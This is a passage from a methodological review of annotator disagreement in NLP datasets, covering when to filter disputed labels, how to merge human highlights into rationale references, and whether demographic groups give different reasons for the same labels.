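Some disputed labels are wrong, and a classifier trained on them learns the mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends resolving disagreement on objective tasks, where it usually means that someone has missed the true label, and preserving it on subjective tasks. HateXplain has both kinds of disagreement. Two researchers reviewed its labels for *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* and found posts marked as hate speech that had no clear target, as well as inconsistent decisions between offensive and hateful.

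*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates three causes of labeling problems. The instructions may be unclear, the item may lack the information needed to label it, or the answer may depend on the annotator's values. The paper lists filtering as a remedy only for items that lack information. For the other two causes, it recommends better instructions or a better set of labels.

Many disputed tweets in Leonardelli and colleagues' data lack information. One says that somebody should have thrown "this clowns bike off the bridge", and without the earlier tweets it is hard to know whether this is a threat or a joke between friends. Removing such a tweet is reasonable, but a team could also supply the context. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed annotators each Reddit comment within its thread. They still found disagreements, and considered many of them defensible alternative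 readings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study that also found subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. For hate speech, then, filtering mostly removes differences of opinion, along with some errors.

The case for filtering is stronger for training data than for test data. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on 900 unanimous tweets and reached an F1 of 0.746, compared with 0.745 from 2,700 tweets at all levels of agreement. Training on disputed tweets did not improve performance on other disputed tweets. A classifier trained only on tweets on which annotators split three to two scored 0.567 on that kind of tweet, compared with 0.574 for the one trained on clearer examples.

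The three-to-two labels still reflected something about the tweets. When the team replaced them with random labels, the F1 of a classifier trained only on them fell from 0.639 to 0.505. Even so, a team on a limited budget would do better to collect more labels with clear majorities.

The best evidence for pruning comes from images. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, trained a system to detect pedestrians in street scenes, with and without the most ambiguous examples. If *y* annotators say that a figure is a person, *n* say that it isn't and nobody is undecided, their measure of ambiguity is

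ambiguity = 1 − 2 |*y* / (*y* + *n*) − ½|,

which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The dataset had no individual votes, so the researchers used a model to estimate them.

Removing training examples with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more improved precision and F1, because the system mistook fewer objects for people. Recall fell slightly because the system missed a few more people. The losses were greatest among people who were partly hidden, for example behind a parked car, because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of them from the training set. These are among the most important people for a driving system to detect. Pruning the test set raised every score for every version of the system tested.

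The researchers recommend looking at a sample of the ambiguous cases before removing any, to see which kinds are overrepresented. Their measure also needs more votes than most text datasets have. With three votes it can only be 0 or 0.67, so a threshold of 0.65 would be the same as a unanimity rule. As the survival formulas showed, that rule removes many clear items along with the ambiguous ones.

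Teams can also try to remove careless annotators instead of disputed items. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several methods for this. On one dataset, no method identified careless annotators more accurately than assuming that no one was careless. On another, two methods helped as long as they removed less than 10% of the annotators. The careless annotators that the methods could detect were often more consistent than the others, presumably because they kept clicking the same answer. A method that looks for erratic behaviour would therefore miss them.

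### Why three votes cannot identify an error

You can't tell from a two-to-one vote whether the third worker made a mistake or disagreed. Suppose everyone considers a post offensive, but each of three workers has a 20% chance of clicking normal by mistake. The chance of two votes for offensive and one for normal is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38%. If nobody makes mistakes but 20% of people consider the post normal, the chance of the same vote is also 38%.

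Adding more workers would not solve this, because a hundred votes would establish that the split is about 80 to 20 but not why. To find out why, a team needs other information about the dissenters, such as whether they would give the same answer again or what reason they had.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) present a statistical model in which a recorded label depends on how people in general read the text, how the particular annotator reads it, how difficult the text is, the annotator's general habits (such as strictness), and passing lapses due to tiredness or distraction. They warn that a study with few annotators or few repeated judgements can't reliably separate these influences. In HateXplain, three workers judged each post, once each.

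Muhumuza and colleagues accept that one vote in a two-to-one split could come from a worker who misread the post. They cite the overlap between highlights as evidence against carelessness, but this overlap shows which words a worker noticed, not whether she would stand by her label.

### Asking annotators to judge the reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, designed a procedure to separate errors from real differences. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs of the same kind as in e-SNLI. They could choose more than one label per pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

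The researchers count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accept their own explanation. They also report a version in which an explanation passes if at least two of the other three annotators accept it.

One pair shows how the two rules can differ. The first sentence says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators gave these reasons:

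| Label | Reason, in short | Own author accepts? | Other annotators who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | The price is five dollars | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neither | The text gives only the lowest price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neither | The text doesn't give the highest price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradicts | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

A unanimity or majority rule would have removed this pair, because no label has more than two of the four votes. The second round allowed the team to keep it. "Follows" is an error whether one relies on its author's reconsidered judgment or the other annotators'. "Contradicts" is an error according to its author's reconsidered judgment, but the other annotators found it acceptable.

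Over the whole dataset, annotators rejected 221 (11%) of their own explanations. This left 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) without any explanation that its author still accepted. The paper's figure of 188 pairs with errors that annotators identified themselves must count pairs with a rejected explanation, since only 129 labels were rejected. The error rate is probably higher than in ordinary data, because the researchers drew the pairs from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

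Real disagreement remained after the errors were removed. The average pair had 1.76 different labels before the second round and 1.50 after annotators withdrew their own errors. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, or to 0.69 under the rule based on colleagues' judgments, but removing labels that few people support inevitably raises agreement somewhat.

The procedure does add information that votes lack. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how strongly the other annotators' judgements of the explanations supported them. The study counts a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, and 47 of the 100 lowest-ranked labels were errors. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers, who gave no explanations, found 35, and a random choice would have found about 15. Judgements from three trained people who had read the explanations were therefore more useful than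 100 votes, though more than half of the lowest-ranked labels were not errors.

That definition also has weaknesses. An annotator who reads three other explanations may give up a sound minority view because it now looks odd, and one who misunderstood the task may misunderstand it again. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own explanations, while the choice of sentence pair made almost no difference. They take this as a sign that people have different but stable interpretations. It could also mean that some people are stricter with themselves, and with only four annotators it is hard to tell. The four were three Chinese master's students and a German postdoctoral researcher (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026, *Fine-Grained Perspectives*), so views that are common elsewhere may be missing from both rounds.

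The main obstacle is annotators' time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to 20 minutes per sentence pair. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds instead. The models wrote explanations for nearly every possible label, however implausible, and then scored them. A classifier improved more when the labels rejected by the models were removed from its training data than when those rejected by the human annotators were removed. But *EVADE* measured improvement by how closely the classifier matched the votes of 100 crowd workers. A model could do well on this measure by rejecting unpopular labels, whether or not they were mistakes.

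## How several highlights are merged into one

After the labels are settled, a team usually has two or three highlights per text and wants to merge them into a single reference. Different merging rules can return very different words from the same highlights.

### Five merging rules

The intersection keeps the tokens that every annotator marked, the union keeps those that anyone marked, and the majority rule keeps those that more than half of the annotators marked. A team can also pick one annotator at random and use that person's highlight unchanged. These four rules produce a hard rationale, while averaging produces a soft one in which each token's weight is the share of annotators who marked it.

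In the invented review "The plot is not good only loud and very long", annotator A marked "not", "good" and "loud"; B marked "loud" and "long"; and C marked "not", "good", "very" and "long".

| Rule | Merged rationale |
|---|---|
| Intersection | nothing |
| Union | not, good, loud, very, long |
| Majority | not, good, loud, long |
| Random annotator | the highlight of A, B or C, with equal chances |
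| Average | 2/3 for not, good, loud and long; 1/3 for very; 0 for the rest |

The intersection is empty even though every pair of annotators shares at least one word. The majority rule returns four words, but none of the three annotators marked that combination. Drawing annotators at random is closely related to averaging. Over many draws, each token appears as often as its average weight implies, but each draw is a highlight that somebody actually made.

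The rule affects the score of an explanation method. Here are the token-F1 scores of four imaginary methods. The last column is the mean of each method's separate scores against A, B and C, which is also its expected score if the team draws one annotator at random.

| Words the method marks | Union | Majority | A, B and C separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| loud, long | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| not, good | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
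| not, good, loud, long | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| not, good, loud, very, long | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The first method matches B exactly, but it ties with the second whether the reference is the union or the majority. The order of the last two methods reverses between those two references. All four methods score 0 against the intersection.

The differences are just as large in real data. In the 50-word Yelp reviews, where each person marked 10 to 12 words, Sen and colleagues found on average 5 words that all three people marked (the intersection) and 22 that at least one of them marked (the union). They compared three neural networks with the human highlights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best network scored 0.79 against the intersection, about 0.7 against individual annotators and 0.64 against the union. The weakest scored 0.59 against the intersection and 0.58 against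 the union. A paper that reported only the union would therefore show a gap of 0.06 between the two networks, compared with 0.20 for the intersection.

With two annotators, keeping the tokens marked by more than half of them gives the intersection of their highlights, while keeping those marked by at least half gives the union. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* uses the term majority voting for a rule that keeps any token marked by at least 50% of the people who gave a highlight. HateXplain has two or three highlights per post, so this rule gives the union for posts with two and a real majority for posts with three.

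*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) merges the HateXplain highlights differently again, scoring explanations against the union of the annotators' highlights. Token-F1 results from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same posts.

### Votes on single words and characters

The majority rule counts votes for each word separately, so it can break up a phrase that only makes sense as a whole. Suppose A had clicked on "good" and "loud" but skipped "not". C still marked "not good", but "not" now has one vote and "good" has two. The merged rationale becomes "good", "loud" and "long", which could be read as praise of a concert.

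Merging can drop a negation even if every annotator marks one. Suppose that in the sentence "The series is not, never was and never will be good", one person marks "not" and "good", the second marks the first "never" and "good", and the third marks the second "never" and "good". The majority rule and the intersection both return only "good". The union and the random draw would keep a negation. Voting on whole phrases would also help, but the team would then have to decide whether "long" and "very long" count as votes for the same phrase.

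Voting on characters can split words as well. In the Toxic Spans task of SemEval-2021, a language-processing competition, programs had to find the toxic parts of online comments, and the organisers decided by majority vote which characters belonged to the reference. According to *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, about 90% of the resulting passages matched word boundaries. The rest included stray spaces, single letters, and "ou" without the "Y" of "You". The team doesn't give a cause, but annotators who started selecting one letter late could have caused such fragments. The team repaired its training data by deleting single characters and extending the other fragments to the start of the word.

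*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that the vote also left nothing marked in 6.1% of the toxic comments in the training set and 19.7% of those in the test set. The annotators may have marked different parts of a comment, so that no character received enough votes, or they may have found the comment toxic as a whole and marked no particular word. A researcher who sees only the merged reference can't tell whether the annotators gave several reasons or none.

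### HateXplain's averaged reference

Mathew and colleagues averaged the highlights for each HateXplain post and used the result, which they call "ground truth attention", to train classifiers. Attention is the weights a neural network uses to combine information from different tokens, and these weights add up to 1. The average weights in the invented review add up to 3, so they have to be rescaled before a network can be trained to match them.

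The simplest way is to divide by the sum. Each majority token would then get 0.222, "very" would get 0.111 and the unmarked tokens would stay at 0. Mathew and colleagues used a softmax function instead. If *s*ᵢ is the share of annotators who marked token *i*, its weight is

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the marked tokens.

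| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| not, good, loud, long (each) | 0.137 | 0.229 |
| very | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| The, plot, is, only, and (each) | 0.070 | 0.008 |

At temperature 1, a word that two of three people marked gets only about twice the weight of a word that nobody marked, and the five unmarked words together get 35% of the total. Mathew and colleagues noticed this problem and introduced the temperature to address it. Lowering it to 0.2 cuts the unmarked words' share to 4%, but it also widens the gap between marked words. "Very" has half as many votes as "loud" but now gets less than a fifth of the weight of "loud". As the temperature approaches 0, the weights of the four majority tokens approach 0.25 each and all other weights approach 0, so the soft reference turns back into a hard one.

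The effect of a given temperature also depends on the length of the text. If the review had 90 more unmarked tokens, the unmarked tokens would get 91% of the weight at temperature 1 and 45% at 0.2. Dividing by the sum avoids this because unmarked tokens always get 0.

Mathew and colleagues tuned the temperature on validation data and say they chose their settings by how well the models classified posts. That is reasonable for a training aid, but it means the contrast between marked and unmarked words in this "ground truth" reflects what helped a classifier as well as what people marked.

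Training on the averaged reference raised the token-F1 between an older recurrent network's attention and the human highlights from 0.37 to 0.51. It lowered BERT's token-F1 from 0.50 to 0.41, although BERT's accuracy rose slightly.

The average gives every highlight the same weight, regardless of the label its annotator had chosen. Equal weighting fits the task, because the team asked people to justify the post's final class. The team tried to have the original annotators do the highlighting but could not always get them, so some highlights may come from people who never labelled the post. This is another reason for caution when comparing workers' labels with their highlights.

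### Trusting some annotators more than others

All the rules so far treat annotators as equally reliable. Arous, Dolamic and colleagues (2021), in *MARTA*, drop this assumption. Their system estimates a reliability *r* between 0 and 1 for each worker while it trains a classifier. It treats *r* as the probability that the worker's label is correct, and also as the probability that the worker is right about whether a given sentence is a reason for the label. (MARTA works with whole sentences instead of tokens.)

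The system first uses the classifier's current predictions and the workers' answers to estimate the true labels, the important sentences and each worker's reliability. It then retrains the classifier on these estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If a document's correct label is known, the system keeps that label fixed.

To see what this does to a vote, suppose the reliabilities are known and the classifier gives a sentence the probability *a* of being a reason. The odds that it really is one are then

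The odds that a word belongs in the merged highlight are *a* / (1 − *a*), multiplied by *r* / (1 − *r*) for each worker who marked it and by (1 − *r*) / *r* for each worker who didn't.

In the invented review, this method can be used with *a* = 0.5 and a reliability of 0.9 for C and 0.6 for A and B. "Very", which only C marked, has odds of 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or a probability of 80%. "Loud", which A and B marked but C didn't, has a probability of 20%. The other three words that C marked are at 90%. If the team keeps every word above 50%, it gets exactly C's highlight, and the votes of A and B don't affect which words are kept.

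That is the right outcome if A and B were careless. But the model counts leaving a sentence unmarked as a vote against that sentence, so a worker who stops after one good reason looks unreliable if the text contains several. The model also uses one number to rate a worker's labels and reasons, which adds to the problem because a person can label texts well and highlight sparingly. Arous and colleagues observe that workers tended to select a single sentence while MARTA selected several. On one of their two datasets, MARTA selected 71% of the sentences that workers had marked, but workers had marked only 22% of the sentences MARTA selected.

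In the two datasets, workers judged whether each of 1,413 Wikipedia articles described a technology that companies commonly use, and whether each of 400 Amazon reviews was about a book. Averaged over ten runs, MARTA's F1 score for predicted labels on the articles was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the best of eight other systems. On the reviews, MARTA scored 0.960 and the best other system scored 0.952.

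Arous and colleagues also compared MARTA with a version that had no human rationales, and took the large gain in accuracy as evidence for weighting workers by reliability. But removing the rationales also removed the weighting, so the comparison can't show that the weighting itself helped. A better test would train the same network on sentences chosen by a plain majority vote. One of the eight other systems did use majority sentences, but it also had a different kind of network.

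A simpler approach is to drop some annotators. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, 2017) describes the filter that raised accuracy from 92% to 96% in the experiment on web searches. For each page, the filter measures how similar each pair of workers' excerpts is and rounds the highest similarity down to the nearest ten per cent. It keeps only workers whose excerpt is at least that similar to someone else's. With three levels of relevance instead of two, the filter raised accuracy from 84% to 91%.

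In the invented review, the highest IoU is 0.40, between A and C. If the filter used IoU to measure similarity, it would drop B, whose best match is 0.25. "Loud" and "long" would then each have one vote out of two, and the majority rule would return only "not good". B's complaints about noise and length were good reasons, so a filter like this works better for tasks with one obvious passage to find than for reviews with several independent complaints.

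The filter also doesn't take into account what the workers concluded from their excerpts. One worker judged a page definitely not relevant to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted in a passage about dogs that needed a new home. A reviewer concluded that the worker had clicked the wrong answer. If another worker had chosen the same passage, the filter would have kept the mistaken judgement.

### Switching rules during training

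A team that only wants to train a classifier can use several merging rules. Tsukamoto and Li (2026), in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, propose SampleOneAgg, which merges each post's highlights separately by intersection, union and majority rule. On each pass through the training data, it picks one of the three results at random for each post. For the invented review, the classifier would see no marked words (intersection), five (union) or four (majority rule), each a third of the time.

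They trained BERT on HateXplain with each rule and compared its explanations with the separate human highlights. AUPRC, in the last column, measures how well a model ranks the human-marked tokens above the others.

| Training reference | Accuracy | Token-F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.664 |
| Intersection | 0.685 | 0.531 | 0.820 |
| Union | 0.676 | 0.579 | 0.873 |
| Majority | 0.684 | 0.562 | 0.859 |
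| SampleOneAgg | 0.690 | 0.569 | 0.872 |

Averaging gave the best accuracy but matched human highlights least well, while the union gave the worst accuracy and matched them best. But the differences in accuracy are small. The test set has 1,924 posts, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and Tsukamoto and Li ran each version only once. The averaged reference's low token-F1 is less likely to be due to chance.

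SampleOneAgg's result is evidence against the idea that soft references teach a model less about human reasons. With three annotators, a token with two votes is in the union and the majority but not in the intersection, so the classifier sees it marked two-thirds of the time. A token with one vote is marked a third of the time, and a token with three votes is always marked. These fractions equal the average weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for yes-or-no decisions on tokens, is linear in the target, so training on random draws and training directly on the averages would give the same loss on average. Something else must account for most of the gap between 0.448 and 0.569. One candidate is the softmax step, if Tsukamoto and Li adopted it from Mathew and colleagues along with the averaging.

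### Are soft references better?

Muscato and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of hard and soft references, and concluded that measures of both kinds "favor softer representations". They used HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a set of Portuguese comments whose annotators agreed more closely on the highlights. They adapted two ways of training a BERT-type classifier on human highlights. In masked rationale prediction (MRP), the model first learns to fill in hidden parts of the human highlight and then to classify. In supervised rational attention (SRA), the method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales*, the model is penalized when its attention differs from the highlight while it learns to classify.

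The hard reference used a threshold of 0.5 to decide which tokens to include, and the soft one gave each token a continuous weight. The researchers also tried three references they call intermediate: the union, all tokens of the text, and randomly sampled tokens. The table shows how well the models' explanations matched human highlights. Where there were several soft versions, "best soft" is the one with the highest token-F1.

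| Method and reference | English IoU | English token-F1 | English AUPRC | Portuguese IoU | Portuguese token-F1 | Portuguese AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, hard | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
| MRP, best soft | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| SRA, hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
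| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| SRA, random tokens | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA, best soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| SRA, other soft | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

These figures don't support a general preference for soft references. In English, the best soft version does better than the hard one in four of six comparisons. In Portuguese, the hard version does better in five of six, and SRA's IoU score is 0.716 with the hard reference and 0.429 with the best soft one. Muscato and colleagues mention that hard references tended to do best for SRA on the Portuguese overlap scores, but they leave this out of their overall conclusion.

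In English, the two soft versions of SRA differ from each other more than the better one differs from the hard version. The soft versions use different loss functions to penalize the gap between attention and highlight. The researchers tried several loss functions for soft references but only the original one for hard references, so soft references had more chances to produce a good result. Both methods also combined soft rationales with soft labels, so it is impossible to tell which change made the difference.

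Random variation could explain some of the gaps, because Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* reports SRA with a hard reference over five seeds, and the standard deviation of the IoU score was 0.005 in English and 0.025 in Portuguese. The English difference between 0.539 and 0.530 could therefore easily be noise. The Portuguese gap of 0.287 is too large to be noise unless the soft version is far less stable than the hard one.

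The hard results have a more serious problem. The explanation scores for SRA with a hard reference are identical, to the third decimal, to the five-seed averages in the earlier paper, and those for MRP in English match figures reprinted there. Muscato and colleagues probably reused these scores instead of retraining the models. If so, small differences in code or scoring could look like effects of the reference. Such differences, rather than the overlap threshold, may explain why MRP's English IoU score is so much lower with the hard reference than with the union. The formula in the paper's appendix doesn't settle the question, because it would make the IoU score equal to token-F1.

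Each Portuguese comment has two highlights, so keeping tokens with at least half of the votes gives the same words as the union. SRA should then have scored about the same with both references, but its IoU was 0.716 with the hard reference and 0.321 with the other. Either the hard reference required both annotators to mark a token, or the two models differed in some other way. Until the cause is known, the large Portuguese advantage is not good evidence for hard references either.

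The strangest result is that, in English, SRA trained on random tokens had the highest IoU score in the table and a token-F1 close to that of the hard version. Muscato and colleagues describe these tokens only as randomly sampled. If they sampled from the words that annotators had marked, the result is unsurprising. If they sampled from the whole post, a model can match human highlights about as well without learning from them, and we could learn little about any of the references from the overlap scores. Muscato and colleagues also count this version among the "softer" ones, although random tokens preserve no information about how many people chose each word.

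Soft references had one clearer benefit, but only for SRA, where the model's predicted label probabilities came closer to the actual split of the annotators' votes in both languages. With MRP, the probabilities moved further from that split.

The researchers also asked five people to rate 40 English explanations from a soft version of SRA, and the ratings varied widely. For one post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, ratings of how convincing the marked words were ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The raters saw no explanations from a hard version, so the study can't show which version's explanations people prefer. Showing raters both versions' explanations for the same posts, without saying which was which, would test this more directly than another overlap score.

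## When people agree on the label but not on the reason

Annotators A and B both label the invented review "The plot is not good only loud and very long" as negative, but the only word they both mark is "loud". A vote on the label counts them as agreeing, even though A objects mainly to the plot and B to the noise and the length. Two people also sometimes mark the same words but choose different labels. To find out whether people share reasons, researchers therefore have to measure agreement on reasons separately from agreement on labels.

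### Six groups with the same labels

Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether people from different backgrounds give different reasons for the same label. They recruited 744 crowd workers through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and divided them into six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, or white). Each person worked on about ten texts, drawn from 480 customer-review sentences (DynaSent), 263 film-review sentences (SST-2) or 500 common-sense questions (CoS-E).

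One person from each group labelled each text and then marked the words that supported the label. Annotators explained their own labels because the team did not want to assign labels that might suit some groups better than others. For the reviews, the team told annotators to mark all the words that showed evidence for the label. For the questions, it used the removal test from Chiang and Lee's study.

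The team compared highlights only on texts that all six people had given the same label. That left 209 of the 480 customer-review sentences, 152 of the 263 film-review sentences and 161 of the 500 questions. To see how typical each group's highlights were, the team paired them with highlights drawn at random from the other five groups and calculated token-F1, repeating the draw 20 times.

On average, white annotators' highlights were the most similar to other people's. Younger Black annotators' highlights were the least similar, mainly in the two sets of reviews. Agreement was highest on the customer reviews and lowest on the common-sense questions. One of these questions is about where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. The team points out that people who agree on this answer might base it on "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

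### What one annotator per group can show

With one annotator per group, a difference on a single text is just a difference between two people. Averages over many texts are more informative but still depend on few people. The film reviews had only 26 annotators per group, so each supplied about six of the 152 highlights that the team compared. Sullivan and colleagues found that people given identical instructions can differ greatly in how much they mark, so a few unusual annotators could shift a group's average. The 20 random draws do not measure this risk because they change only the partners, not the people in the group.

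The design also omits the most important comparison, between two members of the same group. Younger Black annotators may share a view of the texts that differs from everyone else's, or they may differ from one another as much as they differ from other people, and so have no group view. Either case would lower their agreement with the other groups. A second annotator from each group would let the team distinguish these cases.

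The groups are also more clearly separated than they are in the population, because Jakobsen and colleagues excluded people whose survey answers did not match the profile under which Prolific had recruited them. These were often people recruited as Latino who described themselves as white. The team acknowledges that many of the mismatches were probably not mistakes, since people can identify with more than one ethnicity.

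It makes sense to compare only texts whose labels the annotators agreed on, because someone who calls a review positive will mark different words from someone who calls it negative, and the team wanted to study differences in reasons without that effect. But the restriction may leave out the largest differences. Younger Black annotators also agreed less with the others on labels, so the texts they read most differently are especially likely to be missing. The remaining texts may be ones with a few obvious words that anyone would mark.

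A less strict rule would compare any two groups on all the texts where those two agree on the label, whatever the other four people chose. Suppose each annotator independently chooses the most common label with probability *p*, the same for every text. All six agree on 209 of the 480 customer-review sentences (44%), so *p*⁶ = 0.435 and *p* = 0.87. Any two annotators would then both choose that label on *p*² = 76% of the sentences. The true share is probably lower, because annotators disagree more on some texts than on others, but the rule should still keep far more than 44%.

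### Whose highlights the models matched

Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 language models on the same tasks and compared the models' explanations with each group's highlights. They explained the predictions with attention rollout, which combines a model's attention weights across its layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back to the input words. Both methods give every token a score, so the team had to decide how many tokens to count as marked. They set this number separately for each group, using the average share of the text that its members had marked.

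In the review datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except that on the film reviews they matched younger white annotators better than older white ones. The team suggests this is because the film reviews use informal language popular with younger people. The paper's abstract reports that models align best with "older and/or white annotators", while its conclusion mentions only age. On the common-sense questions, the groups hardly differed.

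The amount of text that each group marked offers a simpler explanation:

| Average share of text marked | Customer reviews | Film reviews | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Black, younger | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Latino, older | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Latino, younger | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| White, older | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| White, younger | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

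Older annotators marked more than younger ones in five of the six comparisons on reviews. The exception, white annotators on film reviews, is also the exception in the models' scores.

Random marking gets a higher token-F1 when highlights are longer. The team gave the model a longer highlight whenever the group's highlights were longer, so on the film reviews random marking would score about 0.33 against younger white annotators and 0.25 against younger Black annotators. The gap in length between the groups with the longest and shortest highlights is 5.6 percentage points for the customer reviews, 7.6 for the film reviews and 2.2 for the questions. The average of these gaps is equivalent to about 0.051 in token-F1, close to the average gap of 0.054 that the team found between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups.

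The same concern applies to the models' overall scores. Their token-F1 averaged 0.29, and marking words at random would score about 0.3, or somewhat less because highlights vary in length from text to text. It is doubtful, then, that the models' explanations matched anyone's reasons much better than chance, and the age pattern may only show that older people marked more words. The annotations are public, so someone could check this by recalculating the scores with a measure that corrects for chance.

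Length explains less of the disagreement between the human groups. Younger Black annotators marked the least text in the film reviews. Even if everyone had marked words at random, this difference in length would put their token-F1 with the other annotators about 0.03 below that of younger white annotators. In the customer reviews, however, younger Black annotators marked slightly more text than average and still agreed less with the others.

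### Different labels for the same words

For HateXplain posts that some workers labeled hateful and others offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues found that two workers' highlights had a mean IoU of just under 0.6, whether or not the workers had chosen the same label. Among the pairs with different labels, 58.2% had an IoU above 0.5 and 73.1% had at least 0.3. The average HateXplain highlight covers about 5.5 tokens of a 23-token post, so two random highlights of that length would have an IoU of about 0.13.

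The researchers attribute these disputes to different thresholds for hate, because workers who had misread a post would probably have highlighted other words. The paper's classifiers are less accurate on disputed posts, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since careless labels and different thresholds would both cause it.

One difficulty with this inference is that the workers highlighted each post after the vote on its label. Mathew and colleagues say in their introduction that workers highlighted text that could justify "their classification decision", but in describing the procedure they say it was text that could justify "the final class", which is the label that won the vote. If the workers knew which label had won, they were all justifying the same label, and we would expect similar highlights regardless of why they had disagreed earlier. Replacement workers may also have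 made some of the highlights.

Similar highlights also don't show whether a worker read the post correctly but clicked the wrong button or confused the definitions of hateful and offensive.

The dataset may offer a partial check. For some posts, two workers chose hateful and the third chose normal, so the third should have had nothing to highlight. If many of these posts have words highlighted by all three workers, either at least one person was justifying the winning label instead of their own, or a replacement did the highlighting. Comparing the highlights would then be of little use for understanding the original disagreement.

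It is also unclear how much HateXplain highlights overlap in general. Muscato and colleagues report mean IoUs of 0.35 and 0.67 for their two datasets, but the paper labels both HateBRXplain. The lower figure is presumably for HateXplain, where agreement on highlights was lower. If so, either the posts that some workers labelled hateful and others offensive have unusually similar highlights, perhaps because they contain obvious slurs, or the two teams calculated overlap differently.

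Different thresholds remain a plausible explanation, especially since the line between hateful and offensive is hard to define. A team could test this by asking each worker, before any vote, to justify their own label with a sentence on why the post was or was not hateful.

### Kinds of written reasons

Written reasons can distinguish annotators whose highlights are the same. *LiTEx* sorts written explanations of whether one sentence follows from another into eight kinds, and notes that the same highlights can accompany different explanations and vice versa. In one pair, the first sentence gives a man's phone number as (202) 512-8581 and the second gives it as (555) 512-8581. Two annotators chose contradiction. One wrote "wrong phone numbers", while the other reasoned that the man could have several numbers but that the one listed was probably his only contact. Both would presumably highlight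 the two numbers, but only the second annotator considered that both sentences could be true.

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected reasons like these on a larger scale. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs, at least ten per pair. An earlier paper on the same data, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), calls an explanation ecologically valid if the same person provides the label and the reason. Jiang and colleagues found that people sometimes interpret a pair differently and sometimes choose the same label for different reasons.

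Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*. They took the explanations from LiveNLI and from VariErr NLI, whose annotators later judged one another's reasons, and had a trained annotator sort them into the eight kinds from *LiTEx*. Six kinds rely on the text, for example on the meaning of a word, a logical conflict or something the text does not mention. The other two rely on background knowledge. A second annotator also sorted 100 explanations from each dataset, and Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.83 for LiveNLI and 0.79 for VariErr NLI.

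For each dataset, the researchers compared four people who had labeled and explained the same items. The table shows how often two explanations of the same item were of the same kind, grouped by how the four had voted on the label.

| Votes on the label | VariErr NLI: share of items | VariErr NLI: same kind of reason | LiveNLI: share of items | LiveNLI: same kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
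| All four agree | 44% | 76% | 22% | 62% |
| Three to one | 29% | 60% | 35% | 56% |
| Two to two | 23% | 56% | 23% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 4% | 50% | 20% | 54% |

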